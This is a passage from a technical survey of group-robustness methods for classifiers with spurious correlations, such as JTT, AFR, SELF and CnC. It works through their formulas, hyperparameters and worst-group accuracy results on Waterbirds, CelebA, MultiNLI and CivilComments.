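Another network in the same comparison was trained in full on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on the originals. Its shape bias is only 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's, but it is more accurate on all three test sets, and earlier work found that its features transfer better to outlining objects in images. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that it learned better shape features but that its last layer still favoured texture. However, refitting the standard network's last layer never brought its shape bias near 81.4%, so they conclude that reaching the highest shape bias still requires training the whole network.

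## Training twice and upweighting the first model's errors (JTT)

DFR relies on group labels to find rare examples. JTT has no group labels for its training data, so it treats the examples a first network gets wrong as likely to be rare, then trains all layers of a second network with extra weight on them. Liu and colleagues rely on the fact that an ERM network that has not yet memorized its training set tends to fit the examples that follow the spurious correlation and get many of the others wrong. On Waterbirds, its errors should therefore include most of the waterbirds on land.

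### The algorithm

JTT adds two settings to ordinary training. $T$ is the number of epochs (passes over the training data) for the first model, and $\lambda$ is the weight on its errors.

1. Train an identification model $f_{\text{id}}$ with ERM for $T$ epochs.
2. Classify every training example with this model and collect the ones it gets wrong. They form the error set $E=\{(x_i,y_i): f_{\text{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}$.
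3. Build a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new model on this set with ERM, and use it as the final classifier.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to minimizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

where the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda$ if example $i$ is in the error set and 1 otherwise. With $\lambda=1$ the second model is an ordinary ERM model. Liu and colleagues choose $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate and the $\ell_2$ penalty by the final model's WGA on the validation set, so JTT still needs group labels there. Their search led to these settings:

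| Dataset | $T$ | $\lambda$ | Maximum epochs, final model | Learning rate | $\ell_2$ penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 300 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.00002 | none |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

On the image datasets, the two models share every setting except the length of training. On the text datasets, the best first model used plain stochastic gradient descent and the best final model used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. The search over $\lambda$ for text covered only 4, 5 and 6, so a value above 6 might do better.

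The values of $T$ differ so much mainly because the datasets differ in size. Sixty epochs on Waterbirds come to about 288,000 images, one epoch on CelebA to 163,000 images, and two epochs on CivilComments to 538,000 comments.

### When to stop the first model

JTT needs a first model that makes mistakes on its training data. A network trained to the end with standard settings makes almost none, so the error set would be nearly empty and the second round would be close to plain ERM. Early stopping prevents this, as does the strong $\ell_2$ penalty used on the image datasets.

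If the first model's training stops too soon, the model also gets many ordinary examples wrong, and JTT upweights those too. Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found that WGA was high between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range.

A fully trained model may also help identify minority images. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurs each training image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The idea is that a network classifies majority images by a shared rule that survives blurring, but memorizes minority images by fine details that blurring removes. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups. Kumar then split each class by whether the prediction changed and retrained with equal weight on the four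 resulting sets. WGA rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups. This method removes the need to choose $T$ but requires choosing a blur width, and the result comes from a single run on one dataset.

### Reconstructing the Waterbirds error set

Liu and colleagues do not list how many images from each group the first model misclassifies, but these counts can be calculated from their summary figures. The error set contains 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, or 49 of 56. Those 49 images make up 19.1% of the set, so it has about $49/0.191\approx257$ images.

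For the other groups, they report enrichment, which is a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. Landbirds on water make up 3.8% of the training set and have an enrichment of 6.97, so they are 26.5% of the error set, or 68 images. The same calculation gives 136 waterbirds on water (enrichment 2.40) and about 4 landbirds on land (0.02). The four group counts add up to 257. Unrounded training shares would give 69 landbirds on water, but the published enrichments appear to come from rounded percentages.

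With $\lambda=100$, the second training set has $257\times100+4{,}538=30{,}238$ images, counting copies. Waterbirds on land supply $49\times100+7=4{,}907$ of them, or 16.2%.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
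| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 48.0% |

More than half of the error set comes from waterbirds on water, a majority group. The first model finds only 117 of the 240 minority images (49%), while Kumar's blur test finds 70%. But the first model finds more of the smallest group, waterbirds on land, with 49 images compared with 39 for the blur test.

The reweighting nevertheless removes most of the shortcut. Before reweighting, waterbirds have 85% of the weight among images with water backgrounds and 1.6% among those with land backgrounds. Afterwards they have 68% and 56%, so the background only weakly predicts the type of bird. The reweighting also shifts the class balance, raising waterbirds' share of the total weight from 23% to 64%.

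### Group composition and class balance

On Waterbirds, the error set is useful mainly because it sets the weights of the four groups, and the choice of images within each group hardly matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, WGA fell only from 86.7% to 86%.

Liu and colleagues also replaced images in the error set with random ones, ignoring class but preserving whether the background matched the bird. Replacing the mismatched images lowered WGA slightly, while replacing the matched ones lowered it a lot. They take this as evidence that JTT picks out informative images. A simpler explanation is that the replacement changed the class balance. Of the 140 matched images in the reconstructed error set, 136 are waterbirds, but a random draw of 140 matched images would contain only about 32.

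Removing all the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered WGA by six points, to 80.7%, even though the spurious correlation holds for these images. Liu and colleagues suggest that the images matter because waterbirds are the rarer class and need extra weight on any background. The reconstruction suggests a further reason, which is that without them the second network could learn a reversed shortcut in which water indicates a landbird. With the same $\lambda$, removing them would give landbirds 87% of the weight on water backgrounds. It would also cut the waterbirds' share of the total weight from 64% to 36%, but this leaves the classes about as uneven as before, with landbirds now favored. A smaller $\lambda$ might recover some of the six points.

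Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight only the images that break the correlation. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT on both. On CelebA, these images show blond men and non-blond women, and non-blond women are already the largest group in the training set.

Class balance also matters a lot on the other datasets. Blond women make up about three quarters of the CelebA error set. With 50 copies of each error, blond people's share of the total weight rises from 15% to about 70%.

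On CivilComments, the error set is nearly the same as the set of toxic comments. It has about 30,400 members, and the training set contains 30,515 toxic comments. For every identity, toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and the ratio would be 8.8 if the error set contained only toxic comments. The first model evidently classified almost everything as non-toxic. Including six copies of each error raises the toxic share of the weight from 11% to about 42%, which is roughly what class balancing would do without a first model. Liu and colleagues note that label balancing gives a WGA comparable to group DRO on this dataset.

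### Fixed and changing error sets

JTT collects its errors once. Liu and colleagues tested a variant that starts with the same kind of error set but replaces it every $K$ epochs with the current errors of the second model. They tuned the settings again for each $K$:

| Epochs between updates | WGA, Waterbirds | Average accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
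| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

They conclude that keeping the error set fixed is critical, but their results show only that frequent updates do harm. Updating the set every 30 or 50 epochs gave scores at least as high as the 86.7% of standard JTT.

Frequent updates make the method resemble CVaR DRO, an older way of protecting groups that nobody has labelled. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. The method minimizes the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples that currently have the highest loss:

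$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i\in H_\alpha(\theta)}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here $H_\alpha(\theta)$ is the set of those $\alpha n$ examples, which changes with $\theta$. Any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data has an average loss of at most $J_{\text{CVaR}}$, so lowering $J_{\text{CVaR}}$ limits the average loss of every such group.

In practice the high-loss set contains too few worst-group examples. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the set over the course of training, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. At some points the high-loss set included only a fifth of all waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ gives a high-loss set of 1,387 images, which is also the number of blond men, but the set contains only 13% of them. JTT's error set is about ten times as large and contains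 95% of the blond men.

The comparison is not entirely fair to CVaR DRO. The best $\alpha$ on Waterbirds was 0.2, but waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the data, so CVaR DRO's guarantee did not cover that group. Liu and colleagues tried an $\alpha$ matched to the smallest group only on CelebA.

Learning from Failure (LfF) is closer to JTT, since it also uses the failures of one model to train another. It trains both at the same time and makes the first one deliberately biased. If $p$ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label, its loss is

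$$\ell_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the gradient of the usual cross-entropy. With $q=0.5$, an example with $p=0.9$ keeps 95% of its usual influence and one with $p=0.1$ keeps 32%, so the model concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second model trains with cross-entropy and gives each example the weight

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second model. Suppose the biased model gives the correct label of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1 and the second model gives it 0.6. The losses are 2.30 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.82. For a landbird on land with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the weight is 0.04. These weights keep changing, whereas JTT's stay fixed, and LfF needs the special loss where JTT only stops ordinary training early.

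Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProME* that a fixed error set has its own drawback, because it reflects the features of a separate first model, which may differ from those of the network that trains on it. They instead split the data using a checkpoint from the same training run, according to how clearly an example's features favour its own class over the strongest rival. In a matched comparison, taking the split from the same run gave higher WGA before the last layer was refitted.

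### Gains over ERM

Liu and colleagues tuned all four methods for WGA on the validation set. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second, with CivilComments scored on 16 groups:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% / 97.3% | 75.9% / 96.0% | 78.0% / 91.2% | 86.7% / 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% / 95.6% | 64.4% / 82.5% | 77.2% / 85.1% | 81.1% / 88.0% |
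| MultiNLI | 67.9% / 82.4% | 68.0% / 82.0% | 70.2% / 80.8% | 72.6% / 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% / 92.6% | 60.5% / 92.5% | 58.8% / 92.5% | 69.3% / 91.1% |

JTT raises WGA over ERM by 33.9 points on CelebA, 14.1 on Waterbirds, 11.9 on CivilComments and 4.7 on MultiNLI. It has the highest WGA of the four methods on every dataset. Average accuracy falls most on CelebA, by 7.6 points, and least on CivilComments, by 1.5.

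The makeup of the error set helps explain JTT's small gain on MultiNLI. The set contains 67.1% of the worst group (neutral pairs with a negation), but these pairs make up only 2.2% of the set, which implies about 60,000 errors among the 206,175 training pairs. Language inference is hard enough that a briefly trained model makes many errors unrelated to negation. JTT upweights those errors too, so with six copies of each misclassified pair, the worst group's share of the total weight rises only from 1.0% to about 1.7%.

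### Replacing the second stage with contrastive learning

In *Correct-N-Contrast* (CnC, 2022), Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues also train a regularized first model but use its predictions differently. They train the second network to give similar feature vectors to images of the same class on different backgrounds, using the first model's predicted class in place of the missing background labels.

For each training example, called the anchor, CnC draws positives that have the same class but a different first-model prediction, and negatives that have a different class but the same prediction. If the anchor is a waterbird on water that the first model classified correctly, the positives are waterbirds that it took for landbirds, mostly on land. The negatives are landbirds that it took for waterbirds, mostly on water. With $z$ as the anchor's feature vector scaled to length one, the contrastive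 loss for a positive $z^+$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z^\top z^+/\tau)}{\sum_{m}\exp(z^\top z_m^+/\tau)+\sum_{n}\exp(z^\top z_n^-/\tau)}$$

where the sums run over all the positives and negatives and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls as the anchor moves toward the positives and away from the negatives. The network minimizes a weighted sum of this loss and ordinary cross-entropy.

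Zhang and colleagues report that CnC reaches a WGA of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 83.8% and 81.5% for JTT in their experiments. On CivilComments, CnC's WGA of 68.9% is close to the 69.3% published for JTT, but its average accuracy of 81.7% is almost ten points lower than JTT's. The 83.8% they report for JTT on Waterbirds is also about three points below the 86.7% originally published, which gives an idea of how much results vary between implementations.

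The improvement depends on the first model's predictions. When Zhang and colleagues chose positives and negatives by class alone, WGA on Waterbirds was 62.3%, no better than their ERM baseline of 62.6%. However, the predictions do not have to match the spurious attribute perfectly. They matched it for 94.7% of the images on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA.

An experiment on coloured digits tested the effect of worse first-stage predictions by starting from the true spurious attribute and replacing a growing share of its values at random. With a quarter replaced, WGA fell from 78.4% to 43.6% for JTT and from 80.6% to 53.2% for CnC. Contrastive training is less affected by a poor first stage, but both methods lose a great deal of accuracy.

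### Mislabelled examples in the error set

JTT does not distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. If a landbird on land is labelled as a waterbird, a good first model will classify it as a landbird, and the image will enter the error set. On Waterbirds, the second model's training set would then include 100 copies of the image with the wrong label.

Even with a little label noise, mislabelled examples can outnumber a small group. If 2% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong at random, about 70 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", compared with 55 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. At 10%, there would be about 350 mislabelled landbirds and 50 real waterbirds. Upweighting the mislabelled landbirds would train the second model to classify typical landbirds as waterbirds. Tuning could lead to a smaller $\lambda$ to limit this, but that would also reduce the gain for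 the real minority.

Stopping early makes the problem worse, because networks fit wrong labels late in training. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using photographs labeled by human annotators. After two epochs, the model disagreed with 9.1% of the labels in a set where 8.3% were wrong, and with 39.5% in a set where 39.4% were wrong. After 40 epochs, it disagreed with less than 1% in both. An early-stopped model is therefore a good detector of wrong labels, so JTT, which upweights whatever the model gets wrong, would upweight many mislabeled examples.

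Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped training labels at random and measured the effect on several methods. They did not run JTT under noise, but they included AFR, which also gives more weight to examples that the first model predicts poorly. KNN-RAD is a last-layer method that first corrects labels by a vote among each example's nearest neighbours in feature space. POTER is their own method. The table shows WGA at each noise rate:

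| Dataset | Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| | AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| | KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| | POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| | AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| | KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
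| | POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

AFR loses almost 30 points on Waterbirds at a noise rate of 10%. Group DRO loses 18 points there even though it has group labels for the whole training set, so better group information alone does not solve the problem.

*Denoising after Entropy-Based Debiasing* reports that cleaning the labels before looking for minority examples is ineffective, because denoising methods reduce the influence of examples that are hard to learn, and these include the useful minority examples. It proposes dealing with the spurious correlation first and the noise afterwards. Its method trains a biased model on examples that look both typical and correctly labelled, then selects examples by the entropy of that model's output, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. Entropy does not depend on the given label, so a wrong label does not by itself raise an example's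 chance of selection.

Newer methods for detecting label errors may carry the same risk. Li and colleagues use a fully trained network to find wrong labels by examining which parameters each example's gradient would change. They flag an example if this pattern fits better after they give it the label of the closest other class. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 of their noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average, but they measured overall accuracy, not accuracy on rare groups. A waterbird on land shares its background with thousands of landbirds, so the procedure might flag it as a mislabelled landbird and remove one of only 56 such images, which matter most for worst-group accuracy.

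A clean reference set can help separate the two kinds of error. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights examples by an estimate of how each one affects performance on a group-labelled reference set. WGA fell only slightly when up to 40% of the class labels in the data being weighted were wrong, as long as the reference set stayed clean. Mislabelled minority examples received weights near zero.

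POTER also uses a clean reference, but it doesn't require training a first model on the task. Jo and colleagues take group-labelled validation examples, mainly from the minority groups, and compare them with training examples of the same class in the feature space of a pretrained network. Optimal transport, which finds how to move one collection of points onto another with the least total movement, gives each training example a score $f_i$ for how much it adds to that total. The example's weight is proportional to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on fewer examples. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" gets a low weight because it is far from the real waterbirds on land in the reference set.

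On the standard Waterbirds data, POTER's average weights imply group shares of about 23% for landbirds on land, 24% for landbirds on water, 12% for waterbirds on land and 41% for waterbirds on water. JTT's upweighting of errors gives shares of 13%, 23%, 16% and 48% for the same groups. The two methods produce a similar mix of groups when the labels are mostly right, but only POTER can give wrong labels less weight.

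Noise confined to the minority groups is harder to correct from the training data alone. When Jo and colleagues raised the noise rate in the Waterbirds minority groups from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's WGA dropped from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most of the labels in those groups are wrong, so a vote among neighbours tends to keep the wrong label. POTER still reached 78.3%, but it used a validation set with group labels and correct class labels, both to set the training weights and to tune.

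## Choosing and weighting held-out examples without group labels (AFR and SELF)

DFR needs a group label for every example it might retrain on. JTT doesn't need group labels during training, but it has to train a second network. AFR and SELF, two methods from 2023, avoid both requirements. They run a trained network on held-out data, use its predictions to find the examples it handles badly, and refit only the last layer. AFR weights every held-out example, while SELF uses only a small selected set. Both still use group labels to tune their settings.

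### AFR's weights

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, carry out AFR in four steps:

1. Split the training set at random, with 80% for training the network and 20% as the retraining set.
2. Train the whole network with ERM on the 80% until it converges, with no early stopping or extra regularization.
3. Run the network on the retraining set. Record the probability $p_i$ that it gives to the correct class of each example, and turn this into a weight $\mu_i$.
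4. Starting from the old last layer, minimize the weighted loss plus a penalty for moving away from that layer.

The weight of example $i$, with class $y_i$, is

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma p_i)}{\sum_{j}\beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma p_j)}$$

The class constant $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of retraining examples in class $y$, and $\gamma\ge 0$ sets how much a poor prediction counts. The weights stay fixed during step 4, which minimizes

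$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\phi)+\lambda\,\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_2^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the new last layer and $\hat\phi$ for those of the old one. The penalty strength $\lambda$ has nothing to do with JTT's $\lambda$. It keeps the new layer from fitting the badly predicted examples at the expense of all the others, and from overfitting a small retraining set.

Waterbirds has about 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so the class constant is 3.3 times as large for waterbirds. The table gives the weights of three images with invented probabilities, before the final rescaling and with the landbird constant set to 1:

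| Image | $p$ | Weight at $\gamma=0$ | Weight at $\gamma=4.4$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 0.99 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 3.3 | 0.051 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.10 | 3.3 | 2.13 |

At $\gamma=0$, AFR only balances the classes, regardless of the network's mistakes. At $\gamma=4.4$, the waterbird on land has 42 times the weight of the waterbird on water and 166 times that of the landbird. Within a class, the largest possible ratio is $e^\gamma$, or about 81 here, which is close to the 100 copies JTT makes of each error on this dataset. JTT's weights jump at the decision boundary, though, so an example with $p=0.49$ gets 100 times the weight of one with $p=0.51$. AFR's weights for those two examples differ by 9%.

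Qiu and colleagues report the total weight of each group at $\gamma=4.4$. The other columns follow from the group sizes:

| Group | Expected images in the retraining set | Share at $\gamma=0$ | Share at $\gamma=4.4$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 47.5% | 23% |
| Landbird on water | 37 | 2.5% | 15% |
| Waterbird on land | 11 | 2.5% | 31% |
| Waterbird on water | 211 | 47.5% | 31% |

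The two minority groups' share of the weight rises from 5% to 46%. Waterbirds get 57% of the weight among images with land backgrounds and 67% among those with water backgrounds, almost the same as the 56% and 68% in the reconstruction of JTT's training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes AFR's gains to this implicit group balancing.

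Only about 11 images of waterbirds on land carry 31% of the weight, or nearly 3% each, so one odd or mislabelled image can noticeably change the new layer. The exact weighting formula matters less. When Qiu and colleagues replaced $\exp(-\gamma p)$, WGA on Waterbirds was 89.3% with $(1-p)^\gamma$ and 89.1% with $p^{-\gamma}$, compared with 90.4% for the original. These differences are within the variation between runs.

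### Why the first model can train to the end

JTT has to stop training its first model early because a fully trained network makes almost no errors on its own training data. Such a network still gets many new minority examples wrong, so AFR looks for errors in the 20% of the data held out from training. AFR therefore doesn't need JTT's setting $T$, or a new first model for every regularization strength tried. AFR can also start from a network trained by someone else, provided there are labelled examples from a similar distribution that the network was not trained on.

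Holding out examples for retraining leaves less data for training the feature extractor. When Qiu and colleagues varied the retraining share from 10% to 50%, WGA stayed between 88.8% and 90.4% on Waterbirds and between 80.9% and 84.2% on CelebA. They also argue that a random split will hardly ever leave the retraining set short of minority examples, but their calculation assumes a group that makes up 5% of 10,000 training examples, which would put about 100 in the retraining set. Waterbirds has only 56 training examples of waterbirds on land, so the retraining set would be expected to contain 11 and could easily contain 8 or 14.

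Qiu and colleagues ran AFR themselves and took the JTT and DFR figures from the original papers. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second, with CivilComments scored on 16 groups:

| Dataset | JTT | AFR | DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% / 93.3% | 90.4% / 94.2% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 81.1% / 88.0% | 82.0% / 91.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% / 78.6% | 73.4% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
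| CivilComments | 69.3% / 91.1% | 68.7% / 89.8% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, AFR comes within 2.5 points of DFR even though it refits the last layer on data as skewed as the training set, while DFR uses the validation set, where the backgrounds are already balanced. Qiu and colleagues also tested AFR on chest X-rays, where the hospital system that supplied an image is a spurious clue to pneumonia. WGA was 4.4% with ERM, 56.0% with AFR and 59.8% with DFR. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no known spurious attribute, AFR changed the accuracy on the worst class by only 0.3 points, so it seems fairly safe to use when nobody knows whether a shortcut exists.

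### Why AFR falls short on CelebA

On CelebA, AFR has the same average accuracy as DFR, but its WGA is six points lower. The worst group is blond men and the second-worst is blond women. Qiu and colleagues describe the group of blond women as 14 times larger than the group of blond men, though their training counts (22,880 and 1,387) give a ratio of 16.5.

At $\gamma=0$ blond people have half the total weight, but blond men have only about 3%, which is too little for the new layer to do well on them. Raising $\gamma$ moves weight to badly predicted examples, many of which are blond women. At $\gamma=4$ accuracy rises for both blond groups and falls for both non-blond groups. Qiu and colleagues found no value of $\gamma$ that came close to balancing the four groups.

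The problem is that a group's share of the errors depends on both its size and its error rate. Liu and colleagues' ERM network misclassified 52.8% of blond men. Blond women would contribute no more errors than blond men only if the network misclassified at most 3.2% of the women.

Qiu and colleagues then tested whether a better formula could solve this. They trained a small neural network to set the weights, giving it only the first model's class probabilities and the true class of each held-out example. Its training loss was the average distance of the four group shares from 25%. This loss used the true group labels, so the network was trained directly to balance the groups, yet the shares never settled at 25%. The weights it learned fell roughly exponentially as $p$ rose, with a different constant for each class, much like AFR's weights.

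Refitting the last layer on the same retraining set with weights based on the true group sizes gave 86% WGA, compared with 82.0% for AFR. The frozen features and held-out data were therefore good enough to come close to DFR's 88.3%, and AFR's weights were the main reason it fell short.

The same obstacle applies to any rule that sets weights using only the prediction and the class, because it gives the same weight to a blond man and a blond woman with the same $p$. Let $m(p)$ be the fraction of men among the blond people at each value of $p$. The men's share of the blond weight is then a weighted average of $m(p)$, so it cannot exceed the highest value of $m(p)$. Such a rule can therefore balance the two groups only if men make up at least half of the blond people at some value of $p$.

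The same bound applies to JTT's weights, and tuning cannot remove it for a given first model. Exceeding it requires other information, such as the features, a second model's predictions or some group labels. CnC, which reached 88.8% on CelebA, uses the first model's predictions to change the features. Moving toward perfect balance clearly helped on CelebA, although perfect balance is not always the best target for worst-group accuracy.

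### Selecting both ends of the loss

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use the same information but discard the examples with intermediate loss. They refit the last layer on the $k$ held-out examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss from each class. The high-loss examples stand in for the minority and the low-loss ones for the majority.

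Their theory gives conditions under which some choice of cutoffs balances the two groups in a class. If the network's scores are normally distributed in both groups, it is sufficient that they vary more within the minority than within the majority. The minority then outnumbers the majority at the far end of the range, no matter how rare it is. This is consistent with the CelebA test, because a real held-out set may contain few or no examples that far out.

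When tuned with group labels, the method reached 84.6% on CelebA, compared with 82.0% for AFR. But Ghaznavi and colleagues copied AFR's figure from Qiu and colleagues, and they refit on half of the validation set, while AFR refit on a fifth of the training set. AFR reached 84.2% with a 70/30 split, so little of the difference may come from the selection rule.

Their results on UrbanCars, an image dataset with two spurious attributes, are better evidence for using errors. With group labels for only one of the attributes, DFR reached 79.6% and group DRO 73.1%. AFR reached 80.2%, SELF 83.2% and the two-ended selection 83.5%. Errors can reveal a shortcut that nobody has labelled, whereas balancing on one attribute may leave the model relying on the other.

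### Selecting a small set with SELF

SELF selects examples with a cutoff instead of weighting them. LaBonte and colleagues set aside half of the validation set, score each example in it, and keep the $n$ highest-scoring ones, where $n$ is 20, 100 or 500. They then fine-tune the existing last layer on these examples for a few hundred steps, sampling the classes equally. They don't fit a new layer because it would easily overfit so few examples.

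They compare four ways of scoring an example:

- Misclassification uses the loss of the fully trained model, so it selects the examples with the lowest $p$.
- Early-stop misclassification uses the loss of a checkpoint saved 10%, 20% or 50% of the way through training. This is JTT's signal applied to held-out data.
- Dropout disagreement compares the model's prediction with a second one made after randomly switching off part of the input to the last layer.
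- Early-stop disagreement compares the predictions of the fully trained model and the early checkpoint.

Both disagreement rules use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much two sets of class probabilities differ; it is zero when they are identical. Neither rule uses the true class, so only the selected examples need class labels.

### Why models disagree more on minority examples

Suppose two models use the same two features, the bird and the background, and differ only in how they weight them. The fully trained model gives the bird 0.6 and the background 0.4, and the early checkpoint gives them 0.3 and 0.7. A feature scores $+1$ if it points to "waterbird" and $-1$ if it points to "landbird".

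For a waterbird on water, both models produce a score of 1, so they agree. For a waterbird on land, the full model's score is $0.6-0.4=0.2$ and the checkpoint's is $0.3-0.7=-0.4$, so they predict different classes. Swapping the two models' weights leaves the size of the difference between their scores unchanged, so it does not matter which model relies more on the background.

LaBonte and colleagues prove the general version. Let $c$ and $d$ be the strengths of the core and spurious features, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two models' weights on the spurious feature. If the two weights add up to the same total in both models, the difference between their scores is

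$$|\Delta|\,(c+d)\ \text{ on a minority example},\qquad |\Delta|\,|c-d|\ \text{ on a majority example}$$

The first is always larger when $\Delta\neq0$ and both features are present. But this result compares examples whose features have the same strengths. A majority image with a very clear bird and a vague background can still cause more disagreement than a minority image whose bird and background are both faint. If the two models rely on the background equally, the signal disappears.

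The proof also uses total variation distance to measure disagreement, which for two classes is the difference in predicted probability. When LaBonte and colleagues used that distance in SELF, WGA fell by less than a point on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but by 4 points on MultiNLI and 11 on CelebA. They call the method robust to the choice of distance, which is hard to reconcile with the CelebA result.

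### What SELF achieves

The table gives WGA for each rule, for random selection, and for the simplified DFR from the same experiments. CivilComments has four groups here.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Misclassification | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
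| Dropout disagreement | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Early-stop disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR (simplified) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Early-stop disagreement is the only rule that does reasonably well on all four datasets, and it comes within about three points of DFR on each. Its advantage over random selection is less clear. It scores 5.7 points higher on MultiNLI and 3.7 higher on CelebA, but random selection varies by 4 to 6 points between runs on those two datasets, and random selection does slightly better on CivilComments. Disagreement is more consistent on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points compared with 6.4 for random selection.

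LaBonte and colleagues also counted how much of each selected set came from the worst groups:

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole pool | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Misclassification | 45% | 25% | 51% | 4% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 45% | 7% | 37% | 20% |
| Dropout disagreement | 55% | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| Early-stop disagreement | 67% | 2% | 24% | 4% |
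| Balanced groups | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |

Disagreement raises the minority share above the pool's on every dataset, as the theory predicts. It raises the share more than misclassification does only on Waterbirds, and early-stop disagreement barely changes the share on CelebA. These shares may come from different runs than the main results, since the accuracies listed with them differ by up to nine points.

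Minority share alone therefore can't explain the ranking. On CelebA, misclassification selects exactly the balanced share of blond men but does no better than early-stop disagreement, which selects hardly any. One reason may be that the examples with the highest loss are too hard to be useful. After the adjustment, the last layer correctly classified 25% of the misclassified examples from CelebA and less than 1% of those from CivilComments and MultiNLI. For examples selected by early-stop disagreement, it correctly classified 80% on CelebA, 58% on CivilComments and 53% on MultiNLI.

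The low figures show that a short adjustment did not fit the misclassified examples. They do not support the stronger conclusion of LaBonte and colleagues that a new last layer cannot fit these examples without a change in the features. At most 500 examples are involved, while BERT produces 768 features per input and ResNet-50 produces 2,048, so a linear layer could fit almost any labels if it trained for long enough. On MultiNLI, selecting misclassified examples still gave a higher WGA than DFR.

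Selecting examples by disagreement works whichever of the two models is more biased, which is useful on CivilComments. WGA on this dataset falls as training goes on, so the early checkpoint is the less biased model. JTT and early-stop misclassification assume it is the more biased one.

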